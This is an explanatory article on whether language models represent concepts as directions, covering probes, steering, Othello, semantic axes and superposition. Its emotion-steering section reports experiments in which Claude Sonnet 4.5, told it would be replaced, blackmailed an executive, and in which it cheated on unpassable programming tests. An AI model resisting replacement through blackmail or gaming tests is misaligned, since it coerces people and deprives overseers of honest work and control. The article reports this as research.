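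However, the probe classifies "hot" and "cold" as opposites without determining which is hotter, so it doesn't place words on a scale. It could also rely partly on spelling, because many antonyms differ only by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy". Diera and Scherp also added components associated with antonyms to Llama's hidden states for unrelated word pairs, which raised the share of these pairs that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. They measured the effect only on the probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama uses this information to choose its next word.

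## What shows that a language model represents a concept as a direction?

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's hidden state along a supposed direction and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Such experiments have worked for the gender of nouns, the pieces on a game board, and emotions such as desperation. They support claims about the specific concepts and models tested. At least one direction, for whether an answer is factual, can reverse during a conversation.

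### Some features or all of them

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are represented as directions, from the strong one, that all or nearly all are. Smith thought the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many features represented as directions does not show how many take some other form. Probes and steering vectors can only find directions, so researchers would keep finding examples even if the strong version were false.

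When some readers doubted that even the weak version was well supported, Smith explained that calling it well supported meant only that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong". Smith was most confident that the hypothesis is wrong if it also requires every direction to have a single meaning a person could understand. For instance, a network might use a direction to store a counter for some internal loop, and the counter need not correspond to anything in the text.

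### Concepts as pairs of words

A probe can show only that a feature is readable, while steering can show that the model uses it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) worked out how reading and steering are related for one kind of concept. They define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Gender and language are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

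Researchers had meant three different things by a linear representation of a concept such as gender. They meant that the offsets between paired words like "king" and "queen" share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved how the three are connected at the model's last step. There, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) is the dot product of the final hidden state with the offset between the two words' unembedding vectors, γ(queen) − γ(king). This offset is therefore a probe for gender. If the offsets of all the pairs point the same way, one direction measures gender for every pair, although the scale may differ between king–queen and roi–reine.

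This probe has an advantage over one trained on hidden states. If most French texts in the training data were about men, a probe trained to detect French could improve its score by also responding to maleness. The offset between an English word and its French translation does not contain this correlation.

### From "king" to "queen"

Suppose that after some text the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −1. If the next word is one of the two, the probability that it is "queen" is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If we then add a vector to the hidden state and this raises the dot product by 3, the log-odds become 2 and the probability rises to about 0.88.

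Many different vectors would raise it by 3, and they differ in their side effects. An invented vocabulary of four words shows this. The unembedding vectors are king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), King = (1, 1) and Queen = (2, 1), so the offset for gender is (1, 0) and the offset for a capital letter is (1, 1). The hidden state starts at (−1, −1). The obvious way to steer is to add three times the gender offset, but three times (1, −1) also works:

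| | king | queen | King | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before steering | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Score after adding 3 × (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score after adding 3 × (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both vectors raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from −1 to 2. But the first also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" from −2 to 1, and the most likely word becomes the capitalized "Queen". The second does not affect capitalization, because (1, −1) is at a right angle to the capitalization offset (1, 1). In general, a steering vector must have a positive dot product with the unembedding offset of its own concept and a dot product of zero with the offsets of all causally separable concepts. So the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for changing it.

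### The causal inner product

The two vectors would be the same if the gender and capitalization offsets were at a right angle, but training doesn't determine such angles. If we double the first number of every unembedding vector in the example and halve the first number of every hidden state, all the scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity between the two offsets rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Since the same predictions are compatible with many angles, the ordinary dot product between two concept directions has no guaranteed meaning.

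Park and colleagues therefore looked for a different way of multiplying two vectors, one that gives zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. They named it the causal inner product. To find it, they assumed that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept's value says little about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, doesn't help much in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

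⟨v, w⟩ = v · Cov(γ)⁻¹ w,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The formula is one choice among several that their assumptions allow. It also turns an unembedding offset into a steering vector, by multiplying the offset by Cov(γ)⁻¹.

In the four-word example, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender offset (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points in the same direction as (1, −1), the vector without the side effect. The causal inner product of the two offsets is (1, 1) · (4, −4) = 0, as it should be.

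### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 represents concepts as directions, using 27 concepts. Most came from BATS, an analogy test by Gladkova and colleagues, and the others included pairs of languages and common versus rare synonyms. For each pair of words, Park's team measured how well the offset between the two words' vectors aligned with the average offset of the other pairs for the same concept. The offsets aligned clearly better than those of random word pairs for every concept except thing⇒part.

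Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, though. Fournier and colleagues found that in word2vec, the offsets between countries and the wrong capitals also point in roughly the same direction. Shuffling the pairs within each concept would have been a stricter test.

The French⇒Spanish direction also worked as a probe. It separated the hidden states for French Wikipedia text from those for Spanish text, while the male⇒female direction did not. The steering test used texts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and hardly changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". Adding more of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and brought words such as "lady" and "woman" into the top five.

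Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts. But Lee and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly at right angles. Golechha and others later found that rescaling by the covariance can produce the same result without causal separability. The exceptions in Park and colleagues' results are more informative. The ten concepts involving verbs were related to one another, as were the four pairs of languages. Capitalization was related to every pair of languages except French and Spanish, which have similar rules for capital letters.

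### A probe is not a steering vector

Yao, Li and Liu generalize the difference between reading and steering in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering vector is a displacement from one hidden state to another, while a probe is a rule that assigns a number to each hidden state. Researchers often treat them as the same kind of thing because both are lists of, say, 4,096 numbers.

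When the coordinates of the hidden states change, steering vectors behave like distances and probes behave like slopes. Switching from kilometers to meters turns a distance of 2 kilometers into 2,000 meters, but it turns a slope of 50 meters per kilometer into 0.05 meters per meter, so the first number grows and the second shrinks. Similarly, if the hidden states change from h to Ah, for an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

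Some comparisons between a probe and a steering vector are still meaningful. Yao and colleagues accept a cosine similarity between them if there is a reason to treat the angles in the space as fixed. Adding the probe to a hidden state requires fixed lengths as well. Park and colleagues' causal inner product defines both angles and lengths, so the dispute is then about whether it is the right inner product.

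The same three researchers and Todd Nief make a similar criticism in a follow-up, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park et al., 2026). They call the common practice of adding a probe to a hidden state "a basic type mismatch". They propose adding the probe to the probability-weighted average of all the unembedding vectors instead, then finding the hidden state that corresponds to the new average. They call this dual steering. In the four-word example, the model starts with a probability of 0.27 for the female words and 0.12 for the capitalized ones, so the average is 0.27 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (1, 1). Adding 0.61 × (1, 0) raises the probability of the female words to 0.88 and leaves that of the capitalized ones at 0.12, even though (1, 0) is the vector that caused the unwanted capital letters before.

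Of all hidden states with a given probe reading, dual steering provably finds the one that changes the model's next-word probabilities least. In a test on Google's Gemma-3-4B, the goal was to steer the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" toward a third-person verb. Dual steering moved probability from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains", while ordinary steering also gave much of the probability to "to" along the way. Dual steering needs a good probe, and it applies directly only where a softmax turns the vectors into probabilities.

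### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Park, Choe and Veitch's theorems apply only to the final hidden state, and their paper says it does not address the middle layers. But Lee and colleagues report that linear representations are usually clearest in the middle layers. Probes and steering for sentiment and for reducing toxic language work best there and get worse toward the last layer. A study of hallucination, persuasion, refusal and several other traits in a 28-layer model got its best results at layer 15. Experiments that found non-linear arrangements, however, most often found them at the last layer.

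This is roughly the opposite of what the theory would suggest, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem. Existing explanations for why middle layers often have more useful representations do not explain why those representations are more often linear. Until someone explains this, researchers need to test steering in the middle layers case by case.

Lee and colleagues require a result to be stated with its model, layer, feature and data. For the steering result above, these are LLaMA-2 7B, the final hidden state, the difference between "king" and "queen", and a small set of texts written to end in "king". The resulting claim is much narrower than the claim that language models represent gender as a direction, but it could be refuted by an experiment.

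### Black or white, mine or yours

Research on a model that plays Othello, a two-player board game with 64 squares, showed how much the evidence for a linear representation depends on how the feature is defined. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style model to produce legal moves from the sequence of earlier moves, then tested whether its hidden states contained the board position. As *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes, they trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer neural networks, were highly accurate, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

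In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify pieces as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), rather than as black or white. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes were 62 to 75 percent accurate for black or white, and 99 percent accurate at the fourth layer for mine or yours. The model plays both colors in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on whose piece is whose. A linear probe for mine or yours worked even on a model with a single layer.

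A linear probe can read who owns a piece but not its color, even though color follows from ownership and whose turn it is. Suppose the hidden state records ownership and turn as separate directions. Let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when m and t have the same sign, so its color is the product m × t. A linear probe can only compute am + bt + k, where a, b and k are constants. To recognize black, this must be positive when (m, t) is (+1, +1) and when it is (−1, −1). These two values add up to 2k, so k must be positive. To recognize white, it must be negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). These values also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. Since k can't be both, only a non-linear probe can work out the color, although the hidden state contains all the information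 needed.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researchers described the feature differently from the way the model uses it. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can try other descriptions until one works. The Othello result is more convincing than a result reached by trial and error alone, because the rules of the game give a reason to expect the new description, and because Nanda and colleagues could control the model's moves by adding vectors that changed its representation of who owned a piece.

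### Steering a model with emotions

A successful change is easy to recognize in Othello or in the choice between "king" and "queen". Emotions are harder to define, but they better test whether a direction can influence complex behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

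The model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing each emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the hidden states across its stories, using tokens from the 50th onward, then subtracted the average across emotions. This resembles a semantic axis, except that the average across emotions replaces the opposite pole. They also removed the directions along which hidden states vary most in emotionally neutral text. For most experiments, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

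In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The more strongly an activity's description activated the "blissful" direction, the higher the activity tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). The correlation for the "hostile" direction was −0.74.

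To test whether these directions influenced the choices, they added an emotion's vector to the hidden states at the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half the time would win about 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the original correlation between an emotion's direction and the model's preferences was a good predictor of how adding its vector changed those preferences (r = 0.85).

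The vectors also changed what the model did in longer tasks. In one scenario, the model acted as an email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

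On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, going from strongly subtracting the "desperate" direction to strongly adding it raised the model's rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one such run, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious sign of emotion.

These results are stronger evidence than a shift in the probability of one word, because the vectors came from stories about other characters and still affected emails and computer code in the expected way. The changes in the blackmail scenario were also only 5 percent as long as an average hidden state, compared with 50 percent in the preference experiment, so they are less likely to have pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches.

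But more of a vector did not always mean more of an effect. Blackmail peaked at a small dose of "angry" and then declined, because a very angry model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. These responses make some sense for a person, but they show that moving along a straight line in the space of hidden states need not change behavior steadily. Steering also doesn't establish that a vector contains only the emotion in its label. The "desperate" vector raises the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", so its effect could come partly from urgency. (Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels any of these emotions.)

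### A direction that reverses

All of these experiments assume that a direction has the same meaning wherever it appears. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using a direction for factuality in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by either "Yes" or "No". They fitted a linear probe to tell factual answers from false ones using the hidden state at the answer. With no earlier conversation, the probe separated the two cleanly on questions it had not been fitted on.

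Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the false answers scored higher on the factuality direction than the true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The probe may have been measuring which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than factuality, so they fitted a new probe that also had to classify opposite-day answers correctly.

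The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally declares itself a god. The probe continued to classify basic science questions correctly, but for questions about the topic of the conversation, the answers it had rated as factual now scored lower than the others. The model's own answers to the questions changed too:

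| Questions | Conversation so far | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99% |
| General facts | Opposite day | 12% |
| General facts | Consciousness | 95% |
| General facts | Chakras | 95% |
| Consciousness | None | 86% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 36% |
| Chakras | None | 78% |
| Chakras | Chakras | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues inserted these conversations as though Gemma had written its side, but they got similar results when they had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The reversal was about equally strong across the later layers. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models may therefore be more prone to it, though the smallest model may just be worse at following long conversations.

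The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two AI models argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The readings changed much less after science fiction stories, which were clearly fiction. Perhaps the model represents what is true according to the character it is playing, which matches what is actually true only while that character is a reliable assistant. "True for this character" could then be a stable direction even though "true" is not, much as the Othello model represents "mine" linearly but not "black", though nobody has yet shown that a direction for "true for this character" exists.

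Redefining the feature may not be enough, because the effects of steering can also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used hidden states from just before the answer to find a direction that made the model say "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector made the model say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made the model say "yes" more often. Steering that works in one long conversation therefore may not have the same effect in another.

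Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and concepts, and they do not know what causes the reversals. In their main experiments, they took the hidden states after the answer, so the results do not show that the factuality direction influences the model's output.

The results are still a problem for anyone who wants a fixed dictionary of a model's directions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for building one, learn a large set of directions from hidden states, and researchers usually label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this assumes a direction keeps its meaning throughout a text. Smith had questioned the same assumption, arguing that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary. In small models, Smith found directions that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural,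 but for many of them, the texts with the strongest activations suggested a more specific meaning. The problem would be more serious for a lie detector that relies on the factuality direction, since after the chakras conversation it would tend to accept false answers about chakras and reject true ones.

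## Are the directions for different qualities independent?

Directions for unrelated qualities tend to be nearly at right angles, which makes them nearly independent. But many of the qualities people use to describe things, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, overlap in language models much as they do in people's judgments, so changing one usually changes others. Making a model treat a word as more beautiful, for example, may also change how soft, kind or dangerous the word seems. Researchers disagree about whether this overlap is part of the concepts or a distortion to correct.

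### Three factors behind many scales

Psychologists had already found this kind of overlap in how people rate words. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft–hard or fast–slow. Ratings on different scales turned out to be related. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big.

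Osgood's group found that three factors could reproduce most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In other words, the rating of a word w on a scale s is roughly a linear combination,

rating(w, s) ≈ eₛ × evaluation(w) + pₛ × potency(w) + aₛ × activity(w),

where the weights eₛ, pₛ and aₛ depend only on the scale. The same three factors appeared in many countries.

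A 1958 study in this tradition collected ratings of 360 words on 20 scales. Boutyline and Johnston recently repeated it with 1,750 Americans and added scales for social qualities, such as free–unfree. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Two studies have since compared these ratings with language models.

### The same overlap in language models

Kozlowski and colleagues used the static vectors in the input tables of three sizes of Gemma 3. They kept the 301 survey words that are single tokens and built one semantic axis for each of 28 scales, using ten pairs of antonyms per axis. The words' scores on these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

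The first three principal components explained between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the scores. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 11 percent. The first component was clearly evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. The second ran from words like "plain" and "base" to words like "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". It did not match potency, and Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as "vibrancy".

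Even two axes at right angles would give correlated scores if every soft thing on the list happened to be kind. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also measured the cosine similarities between the axes. Many were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Across pairs of scales, these similarities had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings in the survey. Axes could also overlap by accident because a model has fewer dimensions than features, but such overlap would not match people's ratings this well.

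The many near-right angles agree with Jiang and colleagues' observation that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 tend to have nearly perpendicular directions among the unembedding vectors. Nothing in the training objective fixes these angles. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a concept's unembedding offset often points the same way as its steering vector. Fitting the training text often requires one concept's steering vector to have little effect on another concept, so the two concepts' offsets also end up nearly perpendicular.

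Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in hidden states. They gave two Llama models (3 billion and 70 billion parameters) prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by one of the 360 words. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each prompt, at a layer 30 percent of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one. On 32 axes, correlations with the human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8.

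They also computed the principal components of the 32 axes directly, so the result did not depend on which words were on the list. If two axes of length 1 are at right angles, no single direction can account for more than half of their combined squared length. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, the direction halfway between them accounts for 65 percent. The first three components of the 32 axes accounted for over 45 percent in the small model and over 33 percent in the large one, compared with about 9 percent if all the axes had been at right angles.

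### Making a piano more beautiful

Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the overlap affects what a model does. They asked the model, for example, whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and began its answer for it with "I find piano to be more". They compared the probabilities of the two words before and after adding the beautiful–ugly axis to the hidden states at "piano". The added vector was a third as long as the hidden state.

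Moving "piano" toward "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call it soft. Across all pairs of axes, this spillover tended to be larger when the two axes had a higher cosine similarity. The earlier study had found the same with input vectors. In the smallest Gemma model, steering along one axis changed the answers on the most closely aligned axes by about 10 percentage points on average.

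Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the effect on the quality that Kozlowski and Boutyline meant to change was also about ten times weaker. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, and that its axes are not necessarily more independent.

Adding a vector of length L along one axis changes the projection onto another axis by L times the cosine similarity between the axes. If the cosine similarity is 0.3, moving a word 10 units toward "beautiful" also moves it 3 units toward "soft". We would expect the observed spillover if the later layers compute softness from something close to this projection. The spillover is good evidence that the model uses the axes, but a different steering vector might still change beauty alone.

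### Overlapping directions can be separable

Two features can be read and changed separately even if their directions are almost the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves this in general, and an invented example in two dimensions shows how. Suppose a model represents beauty by adding (1, 0) to a hidden state and softness by adding (1, 0.1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.995. The probe (1, −10) still reads only beauty, because its dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. The probe (0, 10) reads only softness. If the later layers used these two probes, adding (1, 0) would make the piano more beautiful and leave its softness unchanged.

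But such long probes amplify errors. An error of 0.05 in the second coordinate would change both readings by 0.5. The paper also proves that if all the feature vectors and probes have lengths close to 1, different features must be approximately at right angles. The linear representation hypothesis alone therefore doesn't determine whether directions are independent.

### Rescaling the space

The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch rescales the space so that causally separable concepts should be at right angles. Beauty and softness count as separable, since a diamond is beautiful and hard, while a slug is soft and, to most people, ugly. But the formula also assumes that the values of separable concepts are nearly independent for a word drawn at random. This assumption is plausible for gender and language, but much less so for beauty and softness, because people's ratings on such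 scales are strongly related. The formula may therefore not produce the right angle that the theory requires for beauty and softness.

Kozlowski and colleagues applied this rescaling to their word vectors, and the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. They argue that people's judgments of one quality draw on other qualities, so removing the overlap removes real information. Noise may also explain the drop, because rescaling makes the word vectors vary equally in every direction, which magnifies directions in which they originally hardly differed.

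The rescaling was also not meant to improve agreement with people. An axis that separated softness from pleasantness might predict the ratings worse because the raters did not separate them. The drop means that the rescaled axes match human judgments less closely, but not necessarily that they are worse for changing one quality at a time.

A steering vector may have side effects even if it passes the usual test for them. Researchers often check that the log-odds between unrelated words stay the same, but Park and colleagues point out that the probabilities can still change. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.45, "mother" 0.05 and "friend" 0.50. A vector that raises only the score of "mother" by 3 leaves the log-odds of "friend" over "father" unchanged, but it lowers the probability of "friend" to 0.26, although that word has nothing to do with gender.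 Ideally, "mother" would gain probability only from "father".

### Animals, birds and mammals

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They reasoned that adding the vector for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favoring birds over mammals. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with that vector. They proved that, under the causal inner product, the vector for "bird" must be the vector for "animal" plus a vector at a right angle to it.

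For example, let animal = (2, 0, 0), bird = (2, 1, 0) and mammal = (2, 0, 1). The offsets bird − animal = (0, 1, 0) and bird − mammal = (0, 1, −1) are both at right angles to animal. Yet bird and mammal have a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both include the animal vector. So this theory also predicts that related concepts overlap. It requires right angles only between what the members of a category share and what distinguishes them.

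Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, using the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The cosine similarity between a category's vector and the offset from it to a subcategory was close to zero, as predicted, but only with the rescaling.

They also calculated that steering from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by an average of 5.1, and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by an average of only −0.06. However, the second change varied considerably between individual pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of more than three in the odds.

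### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost anything passes such tests. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five invented categories, each of about a hundred unrelated words, and found similar right angles. The right angles remained when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Two random vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma 2B's, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, and rescaling pushes the word vectors further toward right angles.

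A nonsense category of two words shows how this can happen. Let dog = (1, 0) and sandwich = (0, 1), and let each category's vector be the average of its words' vectors. The category containing both words has the vector (½, ½), and its subcategory containing only "dog" has the vector (1, 0). The offset between them is (½, −½), which is at a right angle to (½, ½). The test succeeds because the subcategory's words are also in the larger category, regardless of what the words mean.

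Golechha and colleagues also found that the directions for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although they had expected them to be opposite. This is a weaker objection because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" usually have similar word vectors, and in Park and colleagues' theory joy and sadness would share a component for emotion.

The large number of dimensions can't explain the result by itself. If the vectors for a category and a subcategory were equally long and unrelated, they would be nearly at right angles to each other. The offset between them would then have a cosine similarity of about −0.71 with the category's vector, not zero. Park and colleagues' controls separate this effect from the effect of shared words. In one control, they replaced the true parent category with a random one. In another, they shuffled the vectors among the words, which removes the meaning but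 keeps the lists of words. They ran both with the complete lists and with a separate random 70 percent of the words for each category:

| Cosine between parent and offset | Complete lists | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| True parent | near 0 | near 0 |
| Random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The shuffled vectors pass the test when it uses complete lists, just as "dog" and "sandwich" do, so passing that version is not evidence about meaning. Only the real vectors pass when the test uses separate samples. Golechha and colleagues' explanation does not account for this difference, which suggests that the vectors do reflect the hierarchy, though the effect is much smaller than it appears with complete lists.

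The right angles could still come from pair counts alone, as Nava and Wyart argue. They ran the same test on vectors calculated only from how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet. The cosine similarities were again close to zero for true parents and clearly different for shuffled ones.

The pattern also fails for some concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested mathematical concepts, whose definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, the concept of a group includes all abelian groups. Gangloff took the vectors from the hidden states of language models reading texts about each concept. The predicted right angles did not appear, even when Gangloff estimated the vectors with Park and colleagues' method.

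Gangloff's vectors reflected how close two concepts were in the hierarchy, but not which one included the other. The models had this information in another form. In a model with 32 billion parameters, a linear probe scored true statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" higher than false statements about something that belongs only to the broader category, such as a group that is not abelian, about 98 percent of the time. Park and colleagues used single words and Gangloff used whole texts, so the results do not conflict. But right angles between the unembedding vectors for "animal" and "bird" do not guarantee the same arrangement for concepts that a model puts together from a longer text.

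## Can a model's whole internal state be written as a sum of concepts?

Researchers can rebuild most of a language model's hidden state by adding up directions for concepts. But the sum leaves a remainder, and many different sums can fit the same state. According to the additive claim, a hidden state x is

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Here b is a vector that is the same for every text, each d is a direction of length 1 that stands for one concept, and each f is the strength of that concept at this point in the text. No strength is negative, and nearly all of them are zero. After "fog on the Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the state might be b plus directions for fog, bridges, San Francisco and perhaps a hundred other concepts, out of millions. Most strengths have to be zero because, without that limit, a sum of enough vectors can reproduce any state.

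### The senses of "tie"

Sums of this kind first turned up in static word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what the vector of an ambiguous word represents. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Suppose someone labeled every "tie" in a text with its sense and trained a separate vector for each. Using a version of their random-walk model of text, Arora and colleagues proved that the ordinary vector should then be close to

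tie ≈ α₁ tie(clothing) + α₂ tie(match) + α₃ tie(fasten),

where each weight α is the share of the word's uses that have that sense.

The proof relies on the fact that, in the model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors for the passages it appears in, apart from a linear transformation that is the same for all words. If 70 percent of the passages with "tie" are about football and 30 percent are about clothes, the overall average is 0.7 times the average for the football passages plus 0.3 times the average for the clothes passages.

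To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new one throughout Wikipedia. They then trained a vector for each new word. With 10 or 1,000 such pairs, the new GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. The word's own vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest linear combination of its sense vectors. This test is less strict because the weights could take any value.

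Finding the senses from the word's vector alone is harder, since infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues therefore required all words to share a small set of directions, which they called atoms of discourse. They used sparse coding to look for the atoms and weights that reproduce all the word vectors with the smallest error while using only a few atoms per word. About 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, worked best for 300-dimensional vectors.

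The five atoms for "tie" had these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

One atom represents clothing and two represent sports. The opera atom is a mistake, which is common for a word's last atom. Allowing more than five atoms mostly added noise. In a test, the method chose four of 20 candidate senses for each word. Of those guesses, 65 percent were right, and they covered 75 percent of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

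### Three features in two dimensions

Fitting 2,000 atoms into 300 dimensions is an example of superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose each active feature adds its direction to the state, and a probe reads each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that direction:

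| Active features | State | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, setting negative readings to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, this step still identifies the right two features, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the state is the same as if none were active.

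Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, recall earlier experiments by their team at Anthropic, in which small networks learned superposition during ordinary training if the useful features were rare enough. A large language model has much more room than a plane, because thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. (Not all the remaining overlap is a cost of crowding, since the overlap between qualities like beautiful and soft reflects how people use the words.)

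### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how many dimensions a model's internal state needs to store m features. The paper assumes that the state is exactly a sum of feature directions and that at most k features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. It also requires that a linear probe can read every feature with an error below ε.

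If all directions have length 1, the reading of a feature is its true strength plus the interference from the other active features, and each of these contributes at most its dot product with the feature's direction. If every such dot product is below ε/k, the total interference from k features stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this condition once the number of dimensions d reaches about

d = 4k² ln(m) / ε².

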